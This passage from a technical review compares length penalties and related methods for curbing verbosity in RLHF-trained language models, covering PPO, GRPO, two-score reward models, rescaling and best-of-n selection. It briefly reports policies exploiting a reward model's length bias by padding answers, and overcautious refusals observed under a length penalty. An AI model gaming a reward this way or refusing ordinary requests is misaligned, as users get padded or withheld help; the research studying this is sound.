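Singhal and colleagues tried the scaled penalty in the PPO set-up described earlier, along with two changes that control length indirectly. One raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. The other, reward scaling, subtracted a running mean from each reward and divided by a running standard deviation. The table gives average length in tokens and, in brackets, the win rate against standard PPO. The panel of language models again judged the outputs, with no human comparisons.

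| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Length penalty | failed to converge | failed to converge | 72 (44%) |
| Tripled KL coefficient | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Reward scaling | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |

With the penalty, the reward did not rise during training on WebGPT and Stack, and the researchers give no lengths or win rates for those runs. They also tried a penalty that applied only beyond a set length, which failed in the same way. Training generally converged worse under stricter constraints.

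The length penalty failed on WebGPT because it left the policy little to learn from. Only 2% of standard PPO's reward gain there came from anything other than length. Standard PPO gained 0.82 points of reward while adding 130 tokens. With *N* at 100, the penalty for those tokens would be 1.3σ, which cancels the entire gain if σ is above about 0.63.

The Stack result is harder to explain. About half of the gain did not depend on length, and the penalty would have subtracted only about 0.27σ for standard PPO's 54 additional tokens. The data did contain something besides length to learn, since balancing the preference pairs by length produced a policy that wrote 148 tokens and beat standard PPO. Balancing may have worked better because a new reward model trained on balanced data can learn other features, while a penalty relies on whatever the existing model's score measures besides length. Singhal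 and colleagues did not test this explanation.

On RLCD, training with the penalty succeeded and shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, the shortest of any policy trained with PPO on that dataset. The judges preferred standard PPO, giving the penalised policy a win rate of 44%. Balanced data gave the same win rate with 82-token answers, and the other indirect control did no better with 97-token answers. If the judges favour longer answers at all, the penalised policy did well for the length of its answers. It still wrote more than the SFT model, and its mean reward was 5.20, compared with 5.50 for standard PPO.

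Miao and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 on three newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a different reward model, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*. The penalised policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training, and the researchers attributed this to overcautious refusals. Refusals are short, so a length penalty plausibly encourages them. But the researchers gave examples of refusals without comparing their number with an unpenalised policy's, so the penalty may not be the cause.

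### KL strength, reward scaling and clipping

Tripling the KL coefficient roughly halved the length of answers on WebGPT, from 230 tokens to 120, but did not change length on RLCD. It did worse than standard PPO on all three datasets, probably because a stronger KL penalty suppresses good changes as much as padding.

Reward scaling has much the same effect as changing the KL coefficient β. The reward appears in the formula for the optimal policy only as *r*/β, so subtracting a mean from every reward changes nothing, and dividing by the standard deviation σ is equivalent to multiplying β by σ. Scaling therefore strengthens the KL penalty when σ is above 1 and weakens it when σ is below 1. Its result on WebGPT is nevertheless the best in the table. Answers were 102 tokens shorter than standard PPO's, and the judges did not clearly prefer either policy. On Stack and RLCD, scaling did between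 four and nine points worse than standard PPO.

Reward clipping sets a ceiling *c* and a floor −*c* on the score. If the short egg answer scores 2.5 and the long one 3.5, a ceiling of 2 makes them equal, and the KL penalty then favours whichever answer the SFT model would have been more likely to write. Clipping removes the incentive to raise the score above *c*, whether by adding text or by improving the answer.

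*ODIN* tested clipping the reward at ceilings of 2 and 4 in PPO, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found that a well-chosen ceiling improved scores at lengths close to the SFT model's. A ceiling of 1 hindered learning under another algorithm. With clipping, the KL coefficient made little difference near the SFT model's length. Without clipping, a larger coefficient prevented excessive length growth, but scores fell back towards the SFT model's. Smaller PPO updates also raised the best scores at a given length by about 2.5 points, though this pattern did not hold when they were combined with clipping.

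Some teams routinely clip the reward. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) normalised the reward and clipped it at 0.8. If the normalised scores follow a standard normal distribution, about a fifth of answers hit that ceiling. They used this setting throughout, so their results cannot isolate its effect.

### Tuning a constant penalty on Vicuna

*ODIN* contains the most thorough test of a constant penalty per token. The researchers trained a reward model on 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant, an open collection of conversations. They then used it to train Vicuna-7B with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each sampled answer's score with the score of the answer the policy produces by always choosing the most probable next token.

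They tried four length penalties with PPO, from 0.00005 to 0.001 points per token, and six with ReMax, from 0.000001 to 0.001. At the optimum, these would range from negligible to prohibitive. By the odds formula, with β at 0.01, a value in both searches, 100 extra tokens multiply the odds of an answer by 0.99 at the lowest penalty, by 0.37 at a penalty of 0.0001, and by about 1/22,000 at the highest.

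The researchers compared methods by the curve of score against length described earlier, with GPT-4 as the judge. With both algorithms, policies trained with the penalty scored higher than those trained with the plain reward model at the same average length. Some of this improvement arose because the researchers tried several values of α for each combination of the other settings, so the penalty had more runs than the plain reward model.

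The comparison also covers only a narrow range of lengths. The policies averaged roughly 210 to 260 tokens with ReMax and 185 to 220 with PPO, while Vicuna itself averaged 220. The experiments therefore test keeping a policy near its starting length and do not show what happens to quality when a penalty cuts answers in half.

### A reward model with a separate length score

The penalty did less well than the method that *ODIN* proposes, which separates length from quality inside the reward model. Its last layer produces two scores, *r*^Q for quality and *r*^L for length. Their sum has to predict the labellers' choices. An extra term in the loss,

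$$\left|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\right| - \rho(r^L, \ell),$$

pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. A further term keeps the two sets of weights from overlapping. After training, the developers discard the length score and give PPO or ReMax only *r*^Q.

Shen and colleagues had earlier used a similar method with two models. They trained a small model to learn quickly from deliberately garbled text, in order to capture the length bias and leave a larger model to score content. They too discarded the length model before PPO.

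Unlike a length penalty, the two-score model separates length from quality while the reward model is still learning. The penalty subtracts α times the response length from a finished score, so no single α works well if the score rises steeply for the first hundred tokens and then levels off. The two-score model reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out human preferences fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 scored policies trained with it above the penalised ones at the same length, and the researchers found no need to tune α.

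The accuracies suggest that the two-score model kept a good deal of the length preference. On held-out pairs where labellers preferred the longer answer, it was right 82.4% of the time. On pairs where they preferred the shorter answer, it was right 45.4% of the time, which is better than the ordinary reward model's 39.3% but still below chance. Labellers preferred the longer answer in 66% of all pairs. Together, these figures imply that the two-score model picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, and the ordinary model about 78%.

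A near-zero correlation can coexist with a 73% preference for the longer answer because the training loss computes the correlation across a batch of answers to many different prompts, while the 73% comes from pairs that share a prompt. Huang and colleagues' calibration showed the same discrepancy. Later attempts to reuse the method have had mixed results, and the version Kim and colleagues trained did poorly.

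### The human study

*ODIN* is one of the few studies of a length penalty in which people judged the final policies. Eight college students compared answers from policies trained on the quality score with answers from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Each comparison used 60 prompts and two policies of matched average length, at 230, 245 and 260 tokens for ReMax and at 230 and 240 for PPO. Raters saw the two answers in random order and could rate them as similar.

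The students preferred the quality-score policies in all five comparisons, by the largest margin at 260 tokens. The paper shows the win, tie and loss rates as bars without printing the numbers, so only their order is certain. With 60 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a small lead in any one comparison could be chance. Five leads in the same direction are less likely to be chance, although policies from the same few reward models are not independent.

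The sample counts in the design also don't match. Each sample was supposed to get at least three ratings. Eight raters judging 90 samples each make 720 ratings, enough for 240 samples, but five comparisons of 60 prompts each make 300.

One of the four criteria in the written guideline for raters, "Efficiency and Brevity", was to favour concise information and mark down repetition or detail that did not help understanding. Because average lengths were equal, this gave neither policy an automatic advantage, but it would still favour one that used its words where they were useful. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The quality-score policy corrected the sum in 18 tokens, while the penalised policy took 69 to correct it and add that it was glad to have helped. A study without the brevity criterion might have found a smaller difference.

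The study's main limitation for judging length penalties is that the students compared a penalty with a better reward model, not with ordinary PPO. The results show that they preferred the better reward model, but not whether they would have noticed an improvement from the penalty over ordinary PPO.

### One price for every prompt

The pleasantries in the arithmetic answer illustrate a common objection to length penalties, that no single per-token penalty suits a mix of prompts. Suppose the reward model scores the long egg answer 0.5 points above the short one purely because of length bias, and the long answer has 200 extra tokens. The penalty must exceed 0.0025 points per token to reverse that preference. Suppose also that a full tutorial on knitting a sock deservedly scores 1.0 points above a sketchy one and is 500 tokens longer. The full tutorial keeps the higher reward only if the penalty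 is below 0.002 points per token, so any penalty large enough to correct the egg preference would also make the sketchy tutorial score higher.

The objection is weaker than it first appears, because a constant penalty per token does not impose the same length on every answer. Extra text is still worth including wherever it adds more value than the penalty subtracts. If the reward model measured value correctly, a single penalty rate would be sensible, since a minute of a reader's time counts the same whatever the topic. A tutorial would still be longer than an answer about timing an egg. The problem in the example is the reward model's bias, which is 0.0025 points per token on one prompt and zero on the other. A uniform penalty can correct only a uniform bias. Readers' patience also varies, and a first-time knitter may welcome text that an expert would skip.

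*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* ties different length-penalty levels to special prompts during training. The model learns to associate each prompt with answers of a certain length, so users can later pick a level by choosing a prompt. The method was used for reasoning problems with checkable answers, where users know how much computation they want to use. For an ordinary question, they would have to know in advance how much there is to say.

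The alternative is to learn the price from preference data. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that methods such as balancing suppress length even for questions on which people want detail. They extended the two-score reward model with a third output that looks only at the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r^L(x,y)$$

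A length reward can vary with the prompt. A prompt that asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old should get a large weight *w*, and a question about what makes garlic taste hot should get a small one. This kind of reward can leave long answers with an advantage, whereas a plain length penalty always lowers the reward for them.

Vicuna-7B was trained with PPO on WebGPT comparisons, using reward models of each kind. GPT-4o, rather than people, compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model.

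| Reward model | Mean length | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Ordinary | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Quality score only | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Prompt-dependent length | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

Only the policy trained with the prompt-dependent reward won more often than it lost, and its answers were 33 tokens shorter than the ordinary policy's. The policy trained on the quality score alone won almost as often as it lost, with answers 55 tokens shorter. In the half of the test data where labellers had chosen the longer answer, the quality-score policy won 26% of comparisons and lost 40%, while the prompt-dependent policy won 40% and lost 30%. In the other half, both policies won more often than they lost. This fits the argument that suppressing length uniformly does its harm on questions that deserve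 long answers.

The margins are small, though. Every percentage for the two halves is even, which suggests that each half had only 50 prompts. If so, the overall lead of 37% to 28% is a difference of nine prompts. The comparison shows that a varying length reward can beat a reward with no length component, but it didn't include an ordinary length penalty, so we don't know whether the varying reward would beat a well-tuned constant penalty.

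Bu and colleagues classified comparisons as length-sensitive according to which answer the labeller chose, and the weight *w* is learned from those same choices. It can therefore reflect the kinds of question on which people picked the longer answer, but not whether they were right to pick it. If labellers rely on length most when they cannot check the content, as Steyvers and colleagues' readers seemed to, the reward model will learn to favour long answers on the questions where readers are least able to catch a mistake.

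## Penalties relative to a group of sampled answers

Bu and colleagues' reward model has to learn from labels how long the answer to each prompt should be. The policy's own answers can indicate this without labels. If the policy writes about 100 words when asked about eggs and about 900 when asked how to knit a sock, then 200 words is long for the first question and short for the second. A penalty can therefore compare each answer's length with the lengths of other answers to the same prompt. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each prompt at every step.

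### GRPO's advantage

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and scores them all. Each answer then gets an advantage, which is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here *R̄* and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

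If the developer subtracts a constant cost α per token, the advantage becomes

$$A_i = \frac{(R_i - \bar R) - \alpha(\ell_i - \bar\ell)}{\mathrm{std}(R - \alpha\ell)}$$

Suppose four answers of 40, 80, 120 and 160 tokens all have the same reward. The reward terms and α cancel, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether α is a tenth of a point or a millionth. A penalty too small to matter in PPO can therefore determine the whole update in GRPO when the rewards in a group barely differ.

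The division also limits the effect of large penalties, because the advantages approach those same four numbers as α grows. This may be why the very large penalty in the GRPO experiment described earlier shortened answers only modestly.

Some teams don't divide by σ_R, as in the training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). The penalty then keeps its size, but it still determines how the answers rank whenever their rewards differ by less than their penalties.

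GRPO can also affect length without a length penalty. Its original objective, as described in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), averages each answer's update over its tokens. Each token in a bad 200-token answer is therefore discouraged only a fifth as much as each token in an equally bad 40-token answer.

### Designs for the penalty

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compare several published designs. Most add a length term *S* to the reward with a weight λ. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 places each answer on a scale between the group's shortest and longest:

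$$S_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

The shortest answer gets a bonus of 0.5λ and the longest a deduction of 0.5λ. Wrong answers can lose reward this way but not gain it, because a positive *S* counts as zero for them. The largest bonus and deduction stay the same however much the lengths differ. If the answers in a group range from 100 to 105 tokens, the longest loses as much reward as it would if the range were 100 to 600.

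DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, leaves length alone until an answer nears a maximum ℓ_T. Over the last ℓ_C tokens before that maximum, the deduction grows steadily:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell_i \le \ell_T - \ell_C \\ \dfrac{\ell_T - \ell_C - \ell_i}{\ell_C} & \ell_T - \ell_C < \ell_i \le \ell_T \\ -1 & \ell_i > \ell_T \end{cases}$$

With a maximum of 1,000 tokens and a margin of 200, the penalty is zero for an answer of 800 tokens, half of λ for one of 900, and the full λ for one of 1,000 or more. This discourages extremely long answers but does not penalize a 200-word reply about eggs.

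Other designs penalise only correct answers, so that the policy has no reason to give up early on a hard problem. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for one of these, by Arora and Zanette:

$$R_i = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - m}{s}\right)\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to that prompt. Wrong answers always score zero. On easy questions, the policy's answers are all about equally long, so *s* is tiny and dividing by it makes a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. In a test by Li and colleagues, a small reasoning model trained this way with a weight of 0.2 scored 60.5% on a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, compared with 87.2% after plain GRPO. On harder competition problems, it matched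 plain GRPO.

A correct answer can also end up with a negative advantage when the penalty applies only to correct answers. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct and three wrong answers, in which the penalty cuts the correct answers' rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The reward of 0.2 is higher than the wrong answers' 0 but below the group's mean, so that answer's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17 and GRPO trains the policy away from it.

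Open-ended questions have no single correct answer to check against, so Li and colleagues tried applying the length penalty only to answers whose reward-model score was above a threshold. Every threshold they tried produced lower reward than plain GRPO and shorter answers than the starting model's. A developer can also reverse the condition and penalize only lower-scoring answers for length. In one run from *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, answers at or below the group's mean reward lost up to 0.25 points once they passed 32,768 tokens, while answers above the mean kept their full reward at any length.

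Li and colleagues propose multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it:

$$R_i' = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

An answer of average length keeps 1/(1 + α) of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 1/(1 + 2α). Dividing by the mean length ℓ̄ avoids the problem on easy questions, because the mean does not approach zero when the answers become similar in length. The reward has to be positive, because rescaling a negative reward would favor longer answers. Shortening an answer whose reward is near zero barely changes its reward, so the formula works like a gradual version of the rule that exempts wrong answers.

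### One group under both kinds of penalty

Suppose the policy gives four answers to the egg question, of 10, 40, 150 and 200 words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model gives the 10-word fragment 0.1, the 40-word answer and a padded 150-word version of it 0.7 each, and the 200-word answer with a table of times 0.8. The next table shows each answer's GRPO advantage with no penalty, with the Kimi scale (minus its rule for wrong answers) added to the reward, and with the reward rescaled.

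| Words | Reward | No penalty | Additive, λ = 0.5 | Additive, λ = 1 | Rescaled, α = 1 | Rescaled, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | −1.71 | −1.28 | 0.00 | −1.33 | −1.04 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.65 |
| 150 | 0.7 | 0.45 | −0.04 | −0.50 | −0.03 | −0.24 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 0.81 | −0.21 | −1.09 | −0.12 | −0.37 |

At the milder settings, the additive and multiplicative penalties have nearly the same effect. Both strongly favour the 40-word answer and still discourage the fragment. When the developer doubles the strength, the additive penalty no longer discourages the fragment and ranks the best-scoring answer last of the four. Doubling the multiplicative penalty affects these two answers much less.

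Rescaling can fail in the same way. With a very large α, the rescaled reward is proportional to reward divided by length, which ranks the fragment second of the four answers, ahead of both long ones.

Both methods also make the highest-scoring answer's advantage negative, even at the milder settings. Li and colleagues choose α using a check meant to limit this. In nearly every group, a hypothetical answer with the group's highest reward and average length must have a rescaled reward at least equal to the group's mean. With α at 1, this group passes easily, since the hypothetical answer gets 0.40 and the mean is 0.28. But the check does not cover the actual highest-scoring answer, which is twice the average length.

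They also show that no setting of α can keep every good answer from falling below its group's mean. If all the answers in a group earn the highest reward, the length penalty puts the longer ones below the mean however small α is. They therefore drop such groups from training.

### Rescaled rewards in chat training

Li and colleagues tested rescaling on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two open models from Alibaba. They switched off the models' separate reasoning mode, so the measured length is that of the visible answer. The prompts came from a collection of human votes on Chatbot Arena, and a Skywork reward model scored the answers. Each model trained for 400 steps with eight answers per prompt.

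Language models, not people, judged the results on two benchmarks. The Arena-Hard scores are raw, while the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| | Arena-Hard score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GRPO with rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
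| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On the larger model, plain GRPO doubled the length of Arena-Hard answers, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and raised the score from 77.2 to 90.6. With rescaling, the length stayed at 1,178 tokens and the score reached 92.8. The 2.2-point lead may be chance, but the rescaled policy matched plain GRPO with answers half as long. The scores were not adjusted for length, so any preference for longer answers would have put the rescaled policy at a disadvantage. This is stronger evidence than a length-controlled win alone, because length control can inflate the scores of short answers.

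The growth in length under plain GRPO is surprising, because Fein and colleagues found almost no within-prompt correlation between reward and length in recent Skywork models. Either a small preference for length adds up over hundreds of steps, or the policy learned to add content that the reward model scored highly. The training prompts also affect length. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training against a reward model on mathematics prompts shortened a model's Arena-Hard answers from 466 tokens to 400, while training on chat prompts lengthened them to 729.

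Li and colleagues controlled length with a seemingly negligible penalty. They set α to 0.00133 for chat, compared with 0.33 for mathematics. At the chat setting, an answer twice the average length loses only about 0.13% more of its reward than an answer of average length.

The likely explanation is the shape of the reward, which is a logistic function of the reward model's raw score minus the raw score of a reference answer. When an answer is level with the reference, one more raw point raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, and the penalty is trivial by comparison. When the answer is already six points ahead, another point raises the reward only from 0.9975 to 0.9991, or about 0.16%. Doubling the length then lowers the reward by nearly as much as that extra point raises it. The penalty would therefore start to matter only once the policy comfortably beats the reference answers, which fits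 the pattern during training, when answers grew at first and then became shorter again.

### Cutting answers below their starting length

A later retest was less favourable. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* compares rescaling with an additive penalty from NVIDIA and a new method, using the same open-ended prompts and a Skywork reward model for all three. The researchers tuned each method until its answers, including reasoning text, were about 30% shorter than with training on the quality reward alone. The score averages results from an automatic test of instruction following and two Arena-Hard sets judged by GPT-4.1.

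| Qwen3-4B | Average score | Mean tokens | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 | 3,792 | – |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 100% |
| Rescaling, α = 0.3 | 29.2 | 2,824 | 75.5% |
| NVIDIA's additive penalty | 29.1 | 2,877 | 74.9% |
| New method | 32.3 | 2,845 | 102.0% |

Rescaling lost a quarter of the improvement. This conflicts less with Li and colleagues' result than it appears to, because they only kept answers from growing, while this test made them a quarter shorter than at the start. With α set to 0.1, answers averaged 3,477 tokens and the policy kept 94% of the gain.

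Rescaling and NVIDIA's additive penalty performed almost equally well, which is harder to reconcile with the argument for multiplying. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, additive penalties lowered the task reward at every strength they tried, and the Kimi version made training collapse. But a better-designed additive penalty evidently does about as well as rescaling, as the milder settings in the egg example suggest it should.

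The researchers traced part of the loss to advantages that change sign. They applied rescaling to stored groups of answers and compared the advantages before and after. Between 5% and 19% changed sign, depending on the source of the reward. When they reduced the same rewards to pass or fail, fewer than 1% did, because the gaps between graded scores are much smaller and the penalty can reverse them more easily. They then retrained the policy with every reversed advantage set to zero. It kept 87% of the gain at about the same length, so the reversals had been reducing the gain. All their settings had passed Li and colleagues' check in at least 99.9% of groups.

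Their own method avoids reversals by computing the advantages from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of such answers:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i$$

Here *h* increases from 0 to 1 as the answer gets shorter, and the group's weight λ_g is larger when the good answers have similar scores. In the egg example, only the 40-word answer qualifies. Its advantage rises from 0.45 to about 0.9, slightly above that of the 200-word answer, and the advantages of the other three answers don't change.

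The new method mostly preserved gains in creative writing, as judged by GPT-4.1. Creative writing accounted for about nine tenths of Qwen3-4B's average gain. The instruction-following score fell during training even without a penalty, from 29.2% to 26.9%.

### Lengths set by a reference answer

A group's average length can drift during training. If every answer to the egg question grows from 100 words to 200, each is as close to the average as before, so a penalty based on that average does not increase. Measuring length against a reference answer that the model didn't write avoids this, because the reference's length stays fixed.

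*How2Everything* (2026) uses this approach to train models to write step-by-step instructions. Its length reward is highest within a band around the length of a reference text and falls off outside that band. With this reward, Qwen3-8B's instructions averaged 97 tokens, the same as the references, and scored 48.6 with a model judge. Without it, they averaged 149 tokens and scored 67.0. The researchers attribute the higher score to verbosity. Verbosity may explain some of the difference, but fifty more tokens can also supply a missing step, and the two scores are not enough to tell which happened.

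In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) used a penalty of this kind to train a model that handles 116 million requests a month from internal applications at the Russian company T-Tech. For general chat, they used GRPO with a multiplicative penalty that compared each answer's length with that of a larger Qwen model's answer to the same prompt. They also raised the KL coefficient.

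On a public set of Russian prompts, answers shortened from 1,332 tokens after fine-tuning to 1,261 after GRPO, and the score rose from 92.5 to 95.3. On the company's own prompts, answers grew from 259 tokens to 286, and the score rose from 66.0 to 70.7. Model judges gave these scores. When the team switched to a reward model with a stronger length bias, trained partly on the company's own preference pairs, answers to those prompts grew to 362 tokens despite the penalty and scored lower, at 68.6.

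### Penalties on reasoning text

Many recent models write out their reasoning before the visible answer, and most group-relative penalties were designed to shorten that reasoning. On mathematics and code, a program can check whether the final answer is still correct, so a judge's preference for length doesn't affect the score. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues reached 60.1% on a mathematics competition using 7,923 tokens per problem, while plain GRPO reached 57.1% using 11,079. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, a length-penalised form of GRPO roughly halved token use with little or no loss of accuracy.

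A fixed limit can still cut reasoning too much. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a penalty that began at 8,000 reasoning tokens and removed the whole reward at 16,000 lowered accuracy from 24.6% to 20.9%.

### Penalties in published model reports

NVIDIA has described its length penalties in unusual detail. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that answers quickly grew longer during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning text, although the reward model saw only the final answer. The reward model was a language model, trained partly on human preferences, that compared pairs of answers and rated each answer from 1 to 5.

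The developers scored the reasoning and the visible answer separately on a scale like Kimi's, with a weight of 0.5 for each. They also gave 0.5 points to the response with the shortest reasoning and 0.5 to the one with the shortest visible answer, but only if the response's quality score was in roughly the top fifth of its group. A response that earned both bonuses could therefore gain a two-point advantage over the longest one, half the width of the rating scale. The developers reported that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy, but not how much of the cut came from the visible answers.

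NVIDIA continued to use this approach in later models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses both the adjustment and the bonus. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses RLHF with a small penalty on reasoning length to train a chat model that serves as a teacher.

*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a report on a small model for voice assistants, covers visible answers in the most detail. Both reasoning and answers grew much longer during training, and stronger group-relative penalties limited their length. The developers got better accuracy by alternately tightening and loosening the penalties than by keeping them tight. In the same cycles, they also turned on and off a filter that excludes answers cut off at the token limit from the update.

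The finished model scored 82.5 on NVIDIA's brevity benchmark, up from 80.0 for the Gemma model it started from. The score averages a model judge's rating of quality with a measure of whether answers are longer than human-written references, so a model can raise it by writing less even if quality slips a little. The prompts also ask for short answers, so the benchmark is a poor guide to what users want when they don't specify a length.

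These penalties have had little direct human evaluation. Li and colleagues and the retest relied on model judges and automatic checks, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* supports its claim about accuracy with benchmarks. At T-Tech, annotators checked the judge's verdicts, and Tsymboi and colleagues raised the agreement between the annotators and the judge (Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) from 0.62 to 0.85 by using different judging methods for different tasks. That makes the scores more believable, but the annotators did not compare policies trained with and without the penalty. The human study in *ODIN*, which did not involve GRPO, is still the closest thing to a human evaluation of a length penalty.

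## Length limits when selecting sampled answers

A developer can also control length without changing the reward, by choosing which sampled answers the policy trains on. Best-of-*n* and other forms of rejection sampling already use a selection rule, which can take length into account. PPO and GRPO normally train on every sampled answer, but a developer can drop the long ones before training.

### How selection lengthens answers

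Best-of-*n* picks longer answers whenever reward rises with length among answers to the same prompt. If both follow roughly normal distributions with correlation ρ, the highest-scoring answer is longer than a typical one by an average of

$$\rho \, m_n \, \sigma_\ell$$

Here σ_ℓ is the standard deviation of the lengths, and *m_n* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.42 for 8 draws and 2.34 for 64. With a correlation ρ of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 50 tokens, best-of-8 adds 28 tokens and best-of-64 adds 47. The correlation depends on the reward model. For example, the augmented reward model that Liu and colleagues trained for *RRM* picked shorter answers than an ordinary reward model, even with 8 samples.

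In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of selecting the best of several sampled answers from a 7-billion-parameter chat model. On AlpacaEval, single answers averaged 2,045 characters, best-of-8 answers 2,259 and best-of-64 answers 2,340, which is 14% longer than single answers. With 64 samples, the raw win rate rose from 50.3% to 63.0% and the length-controlled win rate from 50.5% to 61.6%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Judging by the length-controlled rate, most of the improvement was unrelated to length.

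The effect compounds when the policy trains on the winners in repeated rounds. Suppose the standard deviation of lengths is always half the average, the correlation stays at 0.4, and the policy learns to match the winners' average length. Each round of best-of-8 then lengthens answers by 28%, and four rounds make them 2.7 times as long.

The same study ran three rounds of DPO. The first used existing ranked answers. In the next two, the policy generated two answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the better one. Average answer length rose from 1,376 characters before training to about 5,600 after the third round, and some answers contained meaningless repetition. The raw win rate was 57.6%, but the length-controlled win rate was 45.5%. Adding a length term to the DPO loss from the second round on kept the average at 2,045 characters.

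Selection may not explain all of that growth. Two answers from one policy tend to be very similar, and *AIPO* (2024) suggests that DPO works poorly on such pairs and pushes the policy towards long, less informative answers. If so, a better selection rule can slow the growth but not stop it.

### Eight answers under three rules

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the egg question. The developer could keep the one with the highest reward, the one with the highest reward after subtracting 0.002 points per token, or the shortest one within 0.5 points of the best.

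| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Reward minus cost | Within 0.5 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eleven minutes" | 10 | 0.4 | 0.38 | no |
| Time and cold water | 45 | 1.9 | 1.81 | no |
| The same, with a note on large eggs | 70 | 2.1 | 1.96 | no |
| Adds times for soft and medium yolks | 110 | 2.3 | 2.08 | yes |
| The same content, padded | 150 | 2.2 | 1.90 | yes |
| Adds a tip on peeling | 200 | 2.6 | 2.20 | yes |
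| Adds why the white sets first | 260 | 2.7 | 2.18 | yes |
| Adds the green ring and a summary | 340 | 2.5 | 1.82 | yes |

The 260-token answer has the highest reward. With the length penalty, the 200-token answer ranks first, and under the margin rule, the 110-token answer does. The eight answers average 148 tokens, so training on the selected answer would lengthen the policy's answers under either of the first two rules. A penalty can change which answer is selected and still be too small to keep answers from getting longer. Doubling the penalty to 0.004 would also select the 110-token answer.

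The penalty rule has the same weakness as a length penalty in PPO, because a sketchy tutorial on knitting a sock can beat a full one whose extra length is useful. The margin rule would not pick the sketchy tutorial if its reward were well below the best. But it will give up almost half a point of reward to save a single token, which the penalty rule would not.

### Ranking by reward minus a cost

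In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, with and without a length penalty. In each round, the policy answered 20,000 prompts several times each. A reward model ranked the answers, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair for DPO. For the version with the penalty, the researchers subtracted 0.001 points per character from each answer's score before ranking. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer 1,000 characters longer than another then ranks higher only if the reward model predicts that labellers would choose it more than 73% of the time.

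Language models judged both benchmarks in the next table. The lengths are averages on Arena-Hard, for which the paper gives no unit.

| Policy | Mean length | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| DPO on existing pairs | – | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Three rounds, no cost | 656 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Three rounds, with the cost | 382 | 38.1 | 22.1 |
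| Three rounds, UltraRM reward model, no cost | 745 | 20.7 | 24.3 |

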